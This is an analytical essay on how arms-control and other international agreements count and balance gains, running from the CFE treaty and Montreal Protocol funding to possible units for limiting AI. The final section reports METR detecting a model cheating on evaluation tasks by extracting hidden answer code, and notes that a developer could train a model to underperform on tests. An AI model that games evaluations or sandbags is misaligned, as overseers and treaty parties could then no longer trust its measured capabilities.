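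Compromises like this did not help while the starting totals remained in dispute. Douglas Hurd, a British minister, told Parliament (Hansard) that 307 plenary meetings had produced agreement in principle on 900,000 troops a side, including air forces, but that the East would not accept the need for agreed data or effective verification. American officials considered putting off agreement on data if Moscow accepted verification (CIA). NATO offered a version of that trade in December 1985, asking for 30 inspections a year, but the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

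The Pact may have avoided agreement for reasons unrelated to counting. Bluth, who worked from Eastern archives, finds that the Pact was trying to preserve its advantages while constraining West German forces. If so, better data would have exposed the advantage it wanted to keep, and more time spent on definitions would not have produced a deal.

### Five kinds of equipment

The talks that replaced those in Vienna covered heavy weapons from the Atlantic to the Urals. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research body, estimated that NATO had slightly more troops than the Warsaw Pact in 1988, 2.34 million to 2.14 million, but fewer main battle tanks, 22,200 to 53,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority*.

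In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published its own estimates of both sides' forces and claimed rough parity. NATO's commander, John Galvin, rejected the claim (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*). The Pact's figures differed from NATO's, especially on NATO's strength, but an American official called them "in the right ballpark" (Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*). By then the Soviet Union had announced that it would cut 500,000 soldiers and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe (Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*).

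Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris in November 1990. It set equal ceilings for the two groups of states in five kinds of equipment, and a lower limit on what any one country could hold:

| Equipment | Ceiling for each group | Most that one country may hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
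| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

On the institute's 1988 figures, the ceiling on tanks would have required the Pact to give up 33,000 and NATO 2,200. The treaty defined a battle tank as a vehicle weighing at least 16.5 tonnes with a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and counted each one equally, so a new American tank counted the same as an old Soviet one. States had to declare their holdings unit by unit, the kind of detail the Pact had refused to give in Vienna, and admit inspectors to check them. A separate, non-binding agreement in 1992 covered troops, with each country naming its own limit.

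The parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by the end of 1995. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of others east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area. It also reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence and claimed that their weapons were exempt. Other governments refused to ratify until it gave way in June 1991. These episodes show that a simple count is weakest at the limits of its definitions and of the area it covers. But they were visible because everyone had agreed what counted as a tank, and the other signatories could name the divisions in dispute.

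The equal ceilings went out of date quickly. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and several of its members later joined NATO while the treaty still counted them in the Eastern group. A revised treaty signed in 1999 would have replaced the group ceilings with national ones, but NATO members would not ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

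### Why a crude count did better than an index

An index of strength needs a weight for each feature, and each side has an interest in how those weights are set. Jones and the General Board wanted the same outcome but still could not agree on the value of an old ship. To limit weapons by count, the parties need only agree once on the wording of a definition, without deciding whose weapon is better.

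The Vienna talks show that a unit must be easy to observe as well as simple. A soldier is as simple a unit as a tank, but a satellite cannot tell a soldier from a road worker, and armies disagree about who counts as a soldier. Tanks and missile silos are large, last for decades and have few civilian uses, so both sides could estimate their numbers before negotiating, and neither had to trust the other's account of its starting position.

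A numerical limit on its own also encourages states to build whatever it leaves out, as navies did with cruisers and the nuclear powers did with multiple warheads. Jones made this point in 1928 about a British and French plan to limit only cruisers with larger guns, writing that negotiators should not "close the spigot and leave the bunghole open". The CFE treaty was better protected against this because the five categories it limited were the main substitutes for one another in an armoured attack. A state could replace lost tanks with guns or helicopters only up to the ceilings on those weapons.

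Separate ceilings also let each government value the deal in its own way. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers usually pursue disarmament, stability and advantage together, and that the Nixon administration did so in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Officials who disagree about which goal matters most can still approve the same number of launchers, though they would find it harder to approve the same formula for measuring strength.

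These cases are few, and the successful ones had favourable political conditions. The CFE treaty followed a Soviet decision to cut forces the country could no longer afford, when the Warsaw Pact was already collapsing. Almost any sensible rule might have worked by then, though perhaps none would have in 1975. The evidence against the index is stronger, because the yardstick failed even though the two governments were friendly and both wanted an agreement.

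### When inspection helps the inspector's army

Even with a good count of forces, each side needs to know that the other is complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this need is the main obstacle to arms control, because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. The paper calls this the trade-off between transparency and security.

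Their model has two states. In each round, state A either offers B a settlement of their disputes or takes a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. B can secretly invest in arms, which costs it k and succeeds with probability λ. If the investment fails, A still detects it with probability τ, and B can raise τ by opening itself to inspection. A deal gives B better terms in return for not arming. It holds if B would lose more by cheating than it could expect to gain. Leaving out the discount that the model puts on future rounds, the condition is:

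[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here S is the most that A can offer B for complying, and G is B's gain from becoming newly armed. The left side is S multiplied by the chance that A finds out about B's attempt to arm, either because B succeeds and its new arms become known or because A detects a failed attempt.

Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 1, S is 10 and G is 40. The right side is then 3, and A needs to detect at least 22 per cent of failed attempts. If G rises to 80, the right side becomes 7 and A needs to detect 67 per cent, so a more decisive weapon requires closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to monitor than a ban, because one hidden bomb matters far more when the other side has none.

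B's safety sets an upper limit on inspection. As B opens up, A learns where B's bases are and how well they are defended, so A would do better in a war. Beyond some level of openness, A would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. Suppose that level is a detection rate of 50 per cent. If G is 40, any rate between 22 and 50 per cent will support an agreement. If G is 80, no inspection scheme will support one, because A needs a rate of at least 67 per cent and B cannot safely allow more than 50.

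If inspection reveals nothing useful for war, a deal is always possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, A would immediately see B begin to arm and could respond as it would have without an agreement, so the agreement leaves it no worse off. This depends on A staying as ready to respond as before. A state that closes its shipyards or disbands its design teams under a treaty may take longer to respond. The main model also assumes that only B can arm, though Coe and Vaynman extend it in an appendix to two states that can both arm, with similar results.

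### Evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. But the United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. The sites that Iraq guarded most closely were Saddam's palaces and the office in charge of both hiding weapons and protecting him. In captured recordings, his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

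Between the wars, governments limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could watch being built in open shipyards, but failed to limit armies and air forces. The factories and mechanics behind an air force also served civilian aviation, so only inspectors could tell military from civilian use, and Britain refused to admit them. In 1932 its Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level" that was tolerable only because other countries did not know. Ministers feared that if inspectors revealed how low its stocks were, France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

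Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded eight years later, after satellites had made silos easy to count. The missiles covered by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces moved on trucks, so checking them required inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet officials in its own factories. The final terms gave inspectors access to one production plant, where a sensor at the exit showed whether a missile was of the banned type and revealed nothing about the others.

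The Iraqi case is extreme, because few inspecting states are trying to overthrow the government they inspect. In the other cases, a state that feared exposure would have behaved much like one that simply wanted to keep arming. Coe and Vaynman's three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries, but the trade-off need not have caused all of that spending. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that proving compliance without aiding espionage is hard but does not think that enforcement is the first question to ask about a possible agreement.

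The Vienna dispute, which Coe and Vaynman do not examine, fits their argument only partly. The Pact called verification an excuse for spying, and NATO's request for figures by division would have revealed how Eastern forces were organised. But the Pact probably also had more troops than it admitted, so it may have wanted to hide an advantage as well as any weakness.

### The price of measuring parity closely

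Checking that two sides are equally strong takes more information than checking a numerical cap. Inspectors can check a ceiling of 20,000 tanks by counting them, but to check that two armies are equally strong they would also need to know how many of the tanks work, how well their crews shoot and how much ammunition is in store. A general planning an attack would want the same information. The weaker side, as Britain was in 1932, would have the most to lose by disclosing it, because its rival would learn the exact size of its lead.

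Positional concern makes this harder. A state that cares a great deal about any gap in a rival's favour will want to measure the gap precisely, so it will ask for more intrusive inspection. A rival with the same fear will be less willing to allow such inspection. The states that most want exact parity are therefore among the least likely to agree on how to check it.

Negotiators can reduce the information an agreement needs. They can count objects that satellites can see, or use a device that checks a single fact, like the sensor at the missile plant. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, though each side would have to trust that its rival had not penetrated the staff, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq. Negotiators can also set ceilings high enough that a small hidden surplus would not be decisive. If each side has 20,000 tanks,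 an undetected 500 would add 2.5 per cent, but at a ceiling of 1,000 they would add 50 per cent.

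## Can payments and shared benefits make an unequal deal acceptable?

When an agreement favours one side and the parties cannot change its limits, they can add other terms, such as the American promise in 1922 not to fortify Guam and the Philippines. The main additions are matched concessions, side payments and benefit-sharing.

### How each device closes a gap

Matched concessions combine two deals that favour opposite sides. Suppose one deal gives state A a gain of 10 and state B a gain of 6, and another gives A 4 and B 8. Each state scores a deal by Grieco's formula, which takes the state's own gain and subtracts twice any gap in its rival's favour. A lead over the rival does not change the score.

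| | A's gain | B's gain | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First deal alone | 10 | 6 | 10 | −2 |
| Second deal alone | 4 | 8 | −4 | 8 |
| Both together | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

If the deals are offered separately, B refuses the first and A refuses the second, but both accept the pair. The two deals have to start at about the same time. If A collects its 10 at once and B waits five years for its 8, B is behind for those years, and A may lose interest in the second deal once it has gained from the first.

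A side payment needs only one deal, because A can pay B directly until the gap is small enough. Conceding on a linked issue can leave A better off than paying money if the concession matters little to A and helps B a lot.

Benefit-sharing suits a technology whose value nobody knows yet. If the first deal yields 10 for A and 6 for B, and A pays B 2, each gets 8. If the gains then grow tenfold, to 100 and 60, the same payment leaves A with 98 and B with 62. B's score, which is its own gain minus twice the gap, falls to 62 − 2 × 36 = −10. If B had been promised a share of the total instead, its gain would have grown in proportion. The smallest share B will accept is k/(1 + 2k), where k is the weight it puts on the gap. That is 40 per cent when k is 2, as in this example. A 20 per cent share would satisfy only a state whose k is below a third.

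*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology. A state that bargains for a share of the benefits relies instead on what it can withhold.

### Matched concessions in the Tokyo Round

Governments have used matched concessions most often in trade. In rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government cut its tariffs on its partners' exports in return for cuts in their tariffs on its own. Officials usually judged the balance by how much trade the cuts covered, because they could not measure the eventual gains in income.

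They still had to decide which cuts counted as equal. In the Tokyo Round of 1973 to 1979, the industrial countries used a formula that Switzerland had proposed:

new tariff = (a × old tariff) / (a + old tariff)

The coefficient a was 14 for some countries and 16 for others. With a at 14, a tariff of 40 per cent fell to 10.4 per cent and a tariff of 10 per cent fell to 5.8 per cent. Halving both would have left them at 20 and 5 per cent. The formula therefore required more of a country with a few very high tariffs, such as the United States, than of the European Community, whose tariffs were more uniform.

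The round also produced codes on barriers other than tariffs, including product standards, subsidies and government purchasing. These concessions were harder to compare. If a government opens its purchasing to foreign bidders, for example, nobody knows in advance whose firms will win the contracts.

Grieco tested his theory on these codes in *Cooperation among Nations*. He compared how far the United States and the European Community followed and developed six of them in the 1980s. The codes on customs valuation, import licensing and anti-dumping duties worked fairly well, but those on government purchasing, product standards and subsidies did not. Grieco thought fear of cheating could not easily explain the difference, because the same two parties had signed all six codes and expected to keep dealing with each other. He concluded that the Community held back where it expected American firms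 to gain more.

Keohane, one of the scholars Grieco was arguing against, replied that a government bargaining hard for its own benefit would behave in much the same way as one worried about falling behind. Under the purchasing code, for example, when an American firm won a contract from a European telephone authority, a European firm usually lost it. The Community would therefore have resisted even if it cared nothing about America's position. Grieco's comparison shows only that cooperation was weakest where the Community expected the gains to be most lopsided.

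### Paying China and India to give up ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the gases then common in refrigerators. Rich countries had used most of them. China and India had more than a third of the world's people, most of whom did not yet own a refrigerator. Both governments stayed out. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* lists them among 42 states that attended the London meeting of June 1990 without being parties.

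The London meeting created a fund for developing countries. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) proposed that it cover "all agreed incremental costs" and be additional to other aid. An incremental cost is the extra expense of using the safer chemical. If a compressor factory costs $3 million with the old gas and $4 million with a substitute, the fund pays $1 million. Members set the fund at $160 million for its first three years and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined.

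Even with money on offer, developing countries feared depending on the Western companies that were developing the substitutes. After several days of heated talks over how these countries would acquire the new technology, India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would urge her government to join, a day after China made a similar announcement (Los Angeles Times, 1990). China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Seventeen countries joined between June 1990 and the next meeting of the parties, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

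The amended protocol gave developing countries an unusual safeguard in case donors did not deliver the promised money and technology. It recognised that these countries' ability to meet their obligations would depend on that support. A country that did not receive enough could notify the other parties, who could not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they considered the matter.

The Montreal Protocol's fund paid recipients enough to leave them no worse off, but did not try to equalise gains. China and India accepted this, which suggests that neither was much concerned about its position relative to the donors on this subject. The protocol also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members in the chemicals and in products containing them. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits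 the fund and the rules on technology transfer with much of the treaty's success, but rejects the treaty as a model for others. One good reason for caution is that substitutes were available at modest cost and refrigerators have little to do with military power.

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Under a 2016 amendment, they are also reducing a group of substitutes that warm the climate, and the cost is rising. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the protocol's technical panel estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029.

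In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, just over half the lower estimate and 28 per cent less than the $965 million for the previous three years. According to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*, only $360 million is new money, and the rest is unspent funds. Donors can shrink the benefit without breaking a promise because the parties renegotiate the amount every three years. Recipients have less reason to worry than they would under an arms treaty, since reduced funding does not expose them to attack.

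### A rule for dividing the surplus

After members have covered the extra costs, they still have to decide who should get what remains. Rogna and Vogt (2020), in *Coalition Formation with Optimal Transfers when Players are Heterogeneous and Inequality Averse*, work out a rule for climate agreements among countries that, like Grieco's states, dislike having less than others. These countries also dislike having more, though not as strongly.

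The rule first calculates what each member would get if it alone left and the others kept cutting emissions. Each member receives at least that amount, so none can get more by leaving. The rule divides anything left over to maximise the members' combined satisfaction, without making any member less satisfied than it would be in the same agreement without transfers.

Suppose three countries earn a total of 30 under an agreement and would get 12, 10 and 5 by leaving. Those payoffs add up to 27, so the agreement produces a surplus of 3. Because everyone in the model dislikes inequality, the rule gives the whole surplus to the poorest country, for a final division of 12, 10 and 8. If the payoffs from leaving added up to 31, no transfers could keep all three countries in, because transfers redistribute the 30 without adding to it.

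Rogna and Vogt tested the rule in a simulation with 12 regions of the world. In one simulated agreement between the European Union, China, India and Africa, the European Union paid about $2.2 billion, of which Africa received $1.6 billion, India $0.5 billion and China $0.1 billion. Under this rule, no member would leave in 137 of the 4,095 possible groups of regions, compared with 11 groups without transfers. The next best rule, which gave larger shares to regions with lower income per head, achieved this in 100 groups.

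Most of these agreements were small. An agreement was fully stable if no region wanted to leave or join. In the model, with dislike of inequality set at the level suggested by experiments on individuals, no fully stable agreement had more than four of the 12 regions. When the researchers made the dislike of falling behind more than three times stronger, some agreements held nine regions together and achieved at least 95 per cent of the best attainable emission cuts. A further increase reduced the largest agreement to two regions.

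A leader in an arms race would probably reject this rule. In the model, the surplus goes to the weakest member partly because the richer ones dislike being so far ahead, whereas a government that fears its rival welcomes a lead. Arms rivals also gain less by leaving an agreement. A country that quits a climate agreement still benefits from the cuts others make, while a state that quits a two-party arms treaty usually ends it and restarts the race. Rivals may therefore have more surplus to divide than climate partners do, even if they find it harder to agree on how.

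### Offers that bind and offers that do not

A payment that comes after the concession it buys depends on a promise. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict*, a laboratory study, let one player offer another money to settle a dispute before they fought over it at a cost to both. It compared promises that players had to keep with promises they could break.

If the players cared only about money, binding offers would prevent conflict and the proposer would keep most of the gain. With non-binding offers the two would always fight, since the proposer would have no reason to pay. In the laboratory, binding offers did reduce conflict, but 30 per cent of responders refused them, even though proposers offered more equal terms than the theory predicts. Those who refused may have thought the terms unfair or expected to win the fight.

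Non-binding offers also left the players better off, though by less than binding ones. The non-binding offers helped more by reducing what players spent on their conflicts (61 per cent of the improvement) than by preventing conflicts (39 per cent). With binding offers, prevention accounted for 87 per cent of the improvement. The players were risking modest sums of money, so governments that fear for their safety may trust unenforceable promises less.

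No court can force a government to pay its rival, so most treaty promises are closer to non-binding than binding. But governments can make them firmer by paying in advance, leaving the money with a third party, or letting the recipient suspend its own obligations when a payment is late.

### Pathogens in exchange for vaccines

Countries negotiating the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement are arguing about how firm such a promise should be. They want every government to share samples and genetic data quickly when a dangerous new pathogen appears, so that companies can develop vaccines. Developing countries fear that they will hand over pathogens and then wait for the vaccines, as they did early in the Covid-19 pandemic, The Peninsula reports.

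The agreement that countries adopted in May 2025 places the sharing of pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them (WHO, 2025). It would donate at least 10 per cent of its output and sell the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. All parts of the system have to start at the same time, so rich countries cannot receive pathogens under the agreement before the vaccine promise takes effect.

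The adopted text left the working details, including the definition of a participating manufacturer, to an annex. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

In May 2026 the negotiating countries gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival plans from a group of African states and the European Union. Both rely on legally binding contracts, but they differ on who should hold the samples and data, on what conditions users may have access, and when users should owe something in return. Countries also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms on which the WHO would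 later negotiate with each company. By December 2025, more than 80 states, many of them African, had proposed detailed contract terms.

A lower-income country loses most of its leverage once it shares a pathogen. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026), whose headline wrongly says the treaty has been signed, the global health scholar Suerie Moon says that these countries want "ironclad guarantees". Some propose a closed database, open only to users who register and sign a contract with the WHO. Wealthier countries worry that such conditions would slow research. In January 2020 Chinese scientists put the genome of the Covid-19 virus in a public database, and the head of the drug industry's international federation credits this with helping companies develop a vaccine so quickly.

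The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished annex. The negotiators reported significant progress on both access and benefits and planned three more rounds for January, February and March (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). They still aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026, so the annex may not reach some of the companies whose products matter most.

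### Oil and reactors for North Korea

North Korea and the United States tried to solve the same problem by exchanging concessions in stages. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze a small reactor at Yongbyon that could make plutonium for weapons. It also stopped work on two larger reactors and closed the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel. In return, the United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. Until the first of these was complete, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The two governments also promised to move towards normal political and economic relations.

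The negotiators chose forms of payment that would add little to North Korea's military strength. Light-water reactors are harder to use for weapons than the ones North Korea was building, and their fuel would have had to come from abroad. Heavy fuel oil can run power stations but not tanks or aircraft. North Korea also had to satisfy international inspectors about its past nuclear work before it could receive the most important reactor parts.

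The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years. By American estimates, the reactors that North Korea stopped building could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, so the United States got a lot in return for its oil.

The benefits arrived late. Republicans, many of whom opposed the deal, won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, so funding for the oil was uncertain each year. South Korea and Japan agreed to bear most of the cost of the reactors, but builders did not pour the concrete for the first one until August 2002. Washington eased some of its sanctions only in 2000. Meanwhile North Korea was secretly seeking the means to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb.

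When American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, the arrangement collapsed within months. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The evidence about when and why the enrichment work began is too limited to show whether North Korea cheated because the reactors were late or would have cheated anyway. But reactors were poorly suited to an exchange carried out in stages. Half a shipment of oil gives the recipient half the benefit, whereas a reactor is worth nothing until it is nearly complete. North Korea had to keep its commitments for years before it would receive any electricity, and the United States could delay the most valuable part of what it had promised while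 losing little itself.

### Payments that strengthen a rival

A side payment ideally takes little from the giver and is worth a lot to the receiver, but between rivals this can lead the giver to refuse the deal. In the first deal, A gains 10 and B gains 6. If A also gives B a technology that lowers A's gain by 1 and raises B's by 8, the gains become 9 and 14. A's score is then 9 − 2 × 5 = −1, so A refuses. With these numbers, A can accept the transfer only if it is worth less than 7.5 units to B.

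Payments with no military use can also help a rival arm. Suppose B planned to spend 5 units on power stations and 5 on its army. If A gives it power stations worth 5, B can spend all 10 on its army. The American fuel oil could not power North Korean tanks, but it may have freed money or fuel for the government to use elsewhere.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offers a technology with this problem as one of its main rewards. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. The article sets no amounts or deadlines, so a country that thinks it has received too little cannot easily prove a breach.

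Peaceful and military nuclear work overlap. A typical power reactor needs uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Because most of the effort goes into the early stages, a country that has made reactor fuel has already done roughly two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a weapon. Any party may then leave the treaty with three months' notice.

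India showed the danger in 1974, when it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the treaty, and the reactor predated it, but help given under Article IV carried the same risk. The main suppliers began to coordinate limits on their nuclear exports, especially of equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Many developing countries complained that these limits withheld what Article IV had promised. The limits made nuclear technology safer to share, but they also made the promised benefit less valuable to the countries meant to receive it.

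Nuclear assistance has not usually led to weapons. About 30 countries run nuclear power plants and nine have nuclear weapons. Inspections help. Most countries with reactors also buy their fuel abroad instead of enriching uranium themselves, which helps because a supplier can stop selling fuel more easily than it can take back an enrichment plant.

That arrangement protects the supplier and leaves the buyer exposed. In the 1970s Iran bought a share in a European consortium that enriched uranium in France, and lent it money. Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant after its relations with the West collapsed in 1979. Iranian officials have cited this experience as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The argument would be more convincing if Iran had enriched only to the level its power reactor needs, but in 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent.

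## What could an AI agreement count?

Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, because enrichment is a physical property with an agreed unit. AI capability has no comparable unit, so an agreement to limit AI would have to count something related to it, such as the chips a state owns, the computing power (compute) it uses, its models' scores on tests, or the amount and speed of its research.

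Developers train an AI model in two stages. Pretraining is a long calculation that adjusts the model until it predicts a very large body of text and code well. Post-training improves the model's reasoning and its ability to carry out tasks. Using the finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, also takes compute. Many chips can do all three kinds of work, so counting a state's chips does not show what it is using them for.

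Choosing a unit to count in an AI agreement poses the same difficulties as counting warship tonnage or missile launchers. A rival has to be able to check the count, the unit should rise and fall with real capability, and the parties should not be able to shift their effort into something it leaves out.

| Unit of account | Can a rival check it? | Does it track capability? | Where can effort move? |
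|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Fairly well, by visiting data centres and following chip sales | Loosely, since chips may be serving customers | Rented chips, better methods |
| Total compute used | With access to companies' records | Loosely, for the same reason | From customers to research, better methods |
| Compute per training run | With difficulty, since inspectors must know what the chips are doing | Fairly well at first, less each year | Post-training, better methods |
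| Test scores | Only by testing the right model under agreed conditions | Well on the test's own tasks, doubtfully beyond them | Skills the test omits |
| Amount or speed of research | Mostly from inside the developer | Better for future capability than for present | Research under another label |

### Scores that depend on the scorer

Test scores seem the natural choice because they measure capability directly. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, expresses capability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take over it, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected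 answer. The result depended on what METR did with the cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Under a treaty ceiling of 24 hours, the model would have been well within the limit, at three times the limit or at more than eleven times the limit, depending on the figure used. The parties could adopt METR's usual practice of counting cheating as failure, much as START I assigned bombers a fixed number of warheads. But a state under a ceiling wants its models to score low, and this rule would lower the score of any model that cheated. A developer could also train a model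 to do worse on tests than in actual use.

Revising a test can change the scores of existing models. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, while those of two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to theirs therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the version. A treaty that fixed the ratio between two states' horizons would have needed renegotiating after such a change, even though neither state had built anything new.

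Equal ratios may not mean equal gaps in capability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30, and difficulty rises steadily after that. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A rule that held one state's time horizon to a tenth of its rival's would allow a small gap in capability when horizons are short and a large one when they are long.

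A model's test score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

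With the effort setting at "high", Astra scored 54.8 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. With the setting at "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best Standard result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect on an earlier model.

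Press reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits the same mistake in its own coverage. Astra's score was eight times Sol's when both used the Standard harness, compared with thirteen times in the mismatched comparison.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter harness to see what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A treaty would need Standard scores to treat the parties equally, but a state worried about its rival would care about the Provider Adapter scores. It would also worry that the rival had a better harness it had not shown the testers, since a low score shows only that the model did badly in that test.

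Another problem is that a test cannot separate two models that both score close to 100 per cent. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote for METR in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving quickly on tasks a computer can mark but did worse where success is a matter of judgment. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

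OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent when writing code for running models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. METR's lowest estimate gave GPT-5.6 Sol an even chance of success on tasks of 11.3 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeeded less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. The tasks and models differ, so the two results can both be right, but rivals could argue for years about which one a treaty should use.

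A developer can test a model properly only after building at least part of it, so a ceiling on test scores would give inspectors little to look for until a state had already exceeded that ceiling.

### OpenAI's proposed measure

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues for comparing companies by perplexity, which developers can track during pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it has not seen, and lower is better. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37 per cent and GPT-4 gave it 40 per cent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports a log-perplexity of about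 0.76, or 47 per cent on the same assumption, for models that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems consistently.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit and on the safety goals they must meet before anyone passes it. A limit on perplexity, unlike one on compute, would still bind a developer that learned to train a better model with the same chips. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

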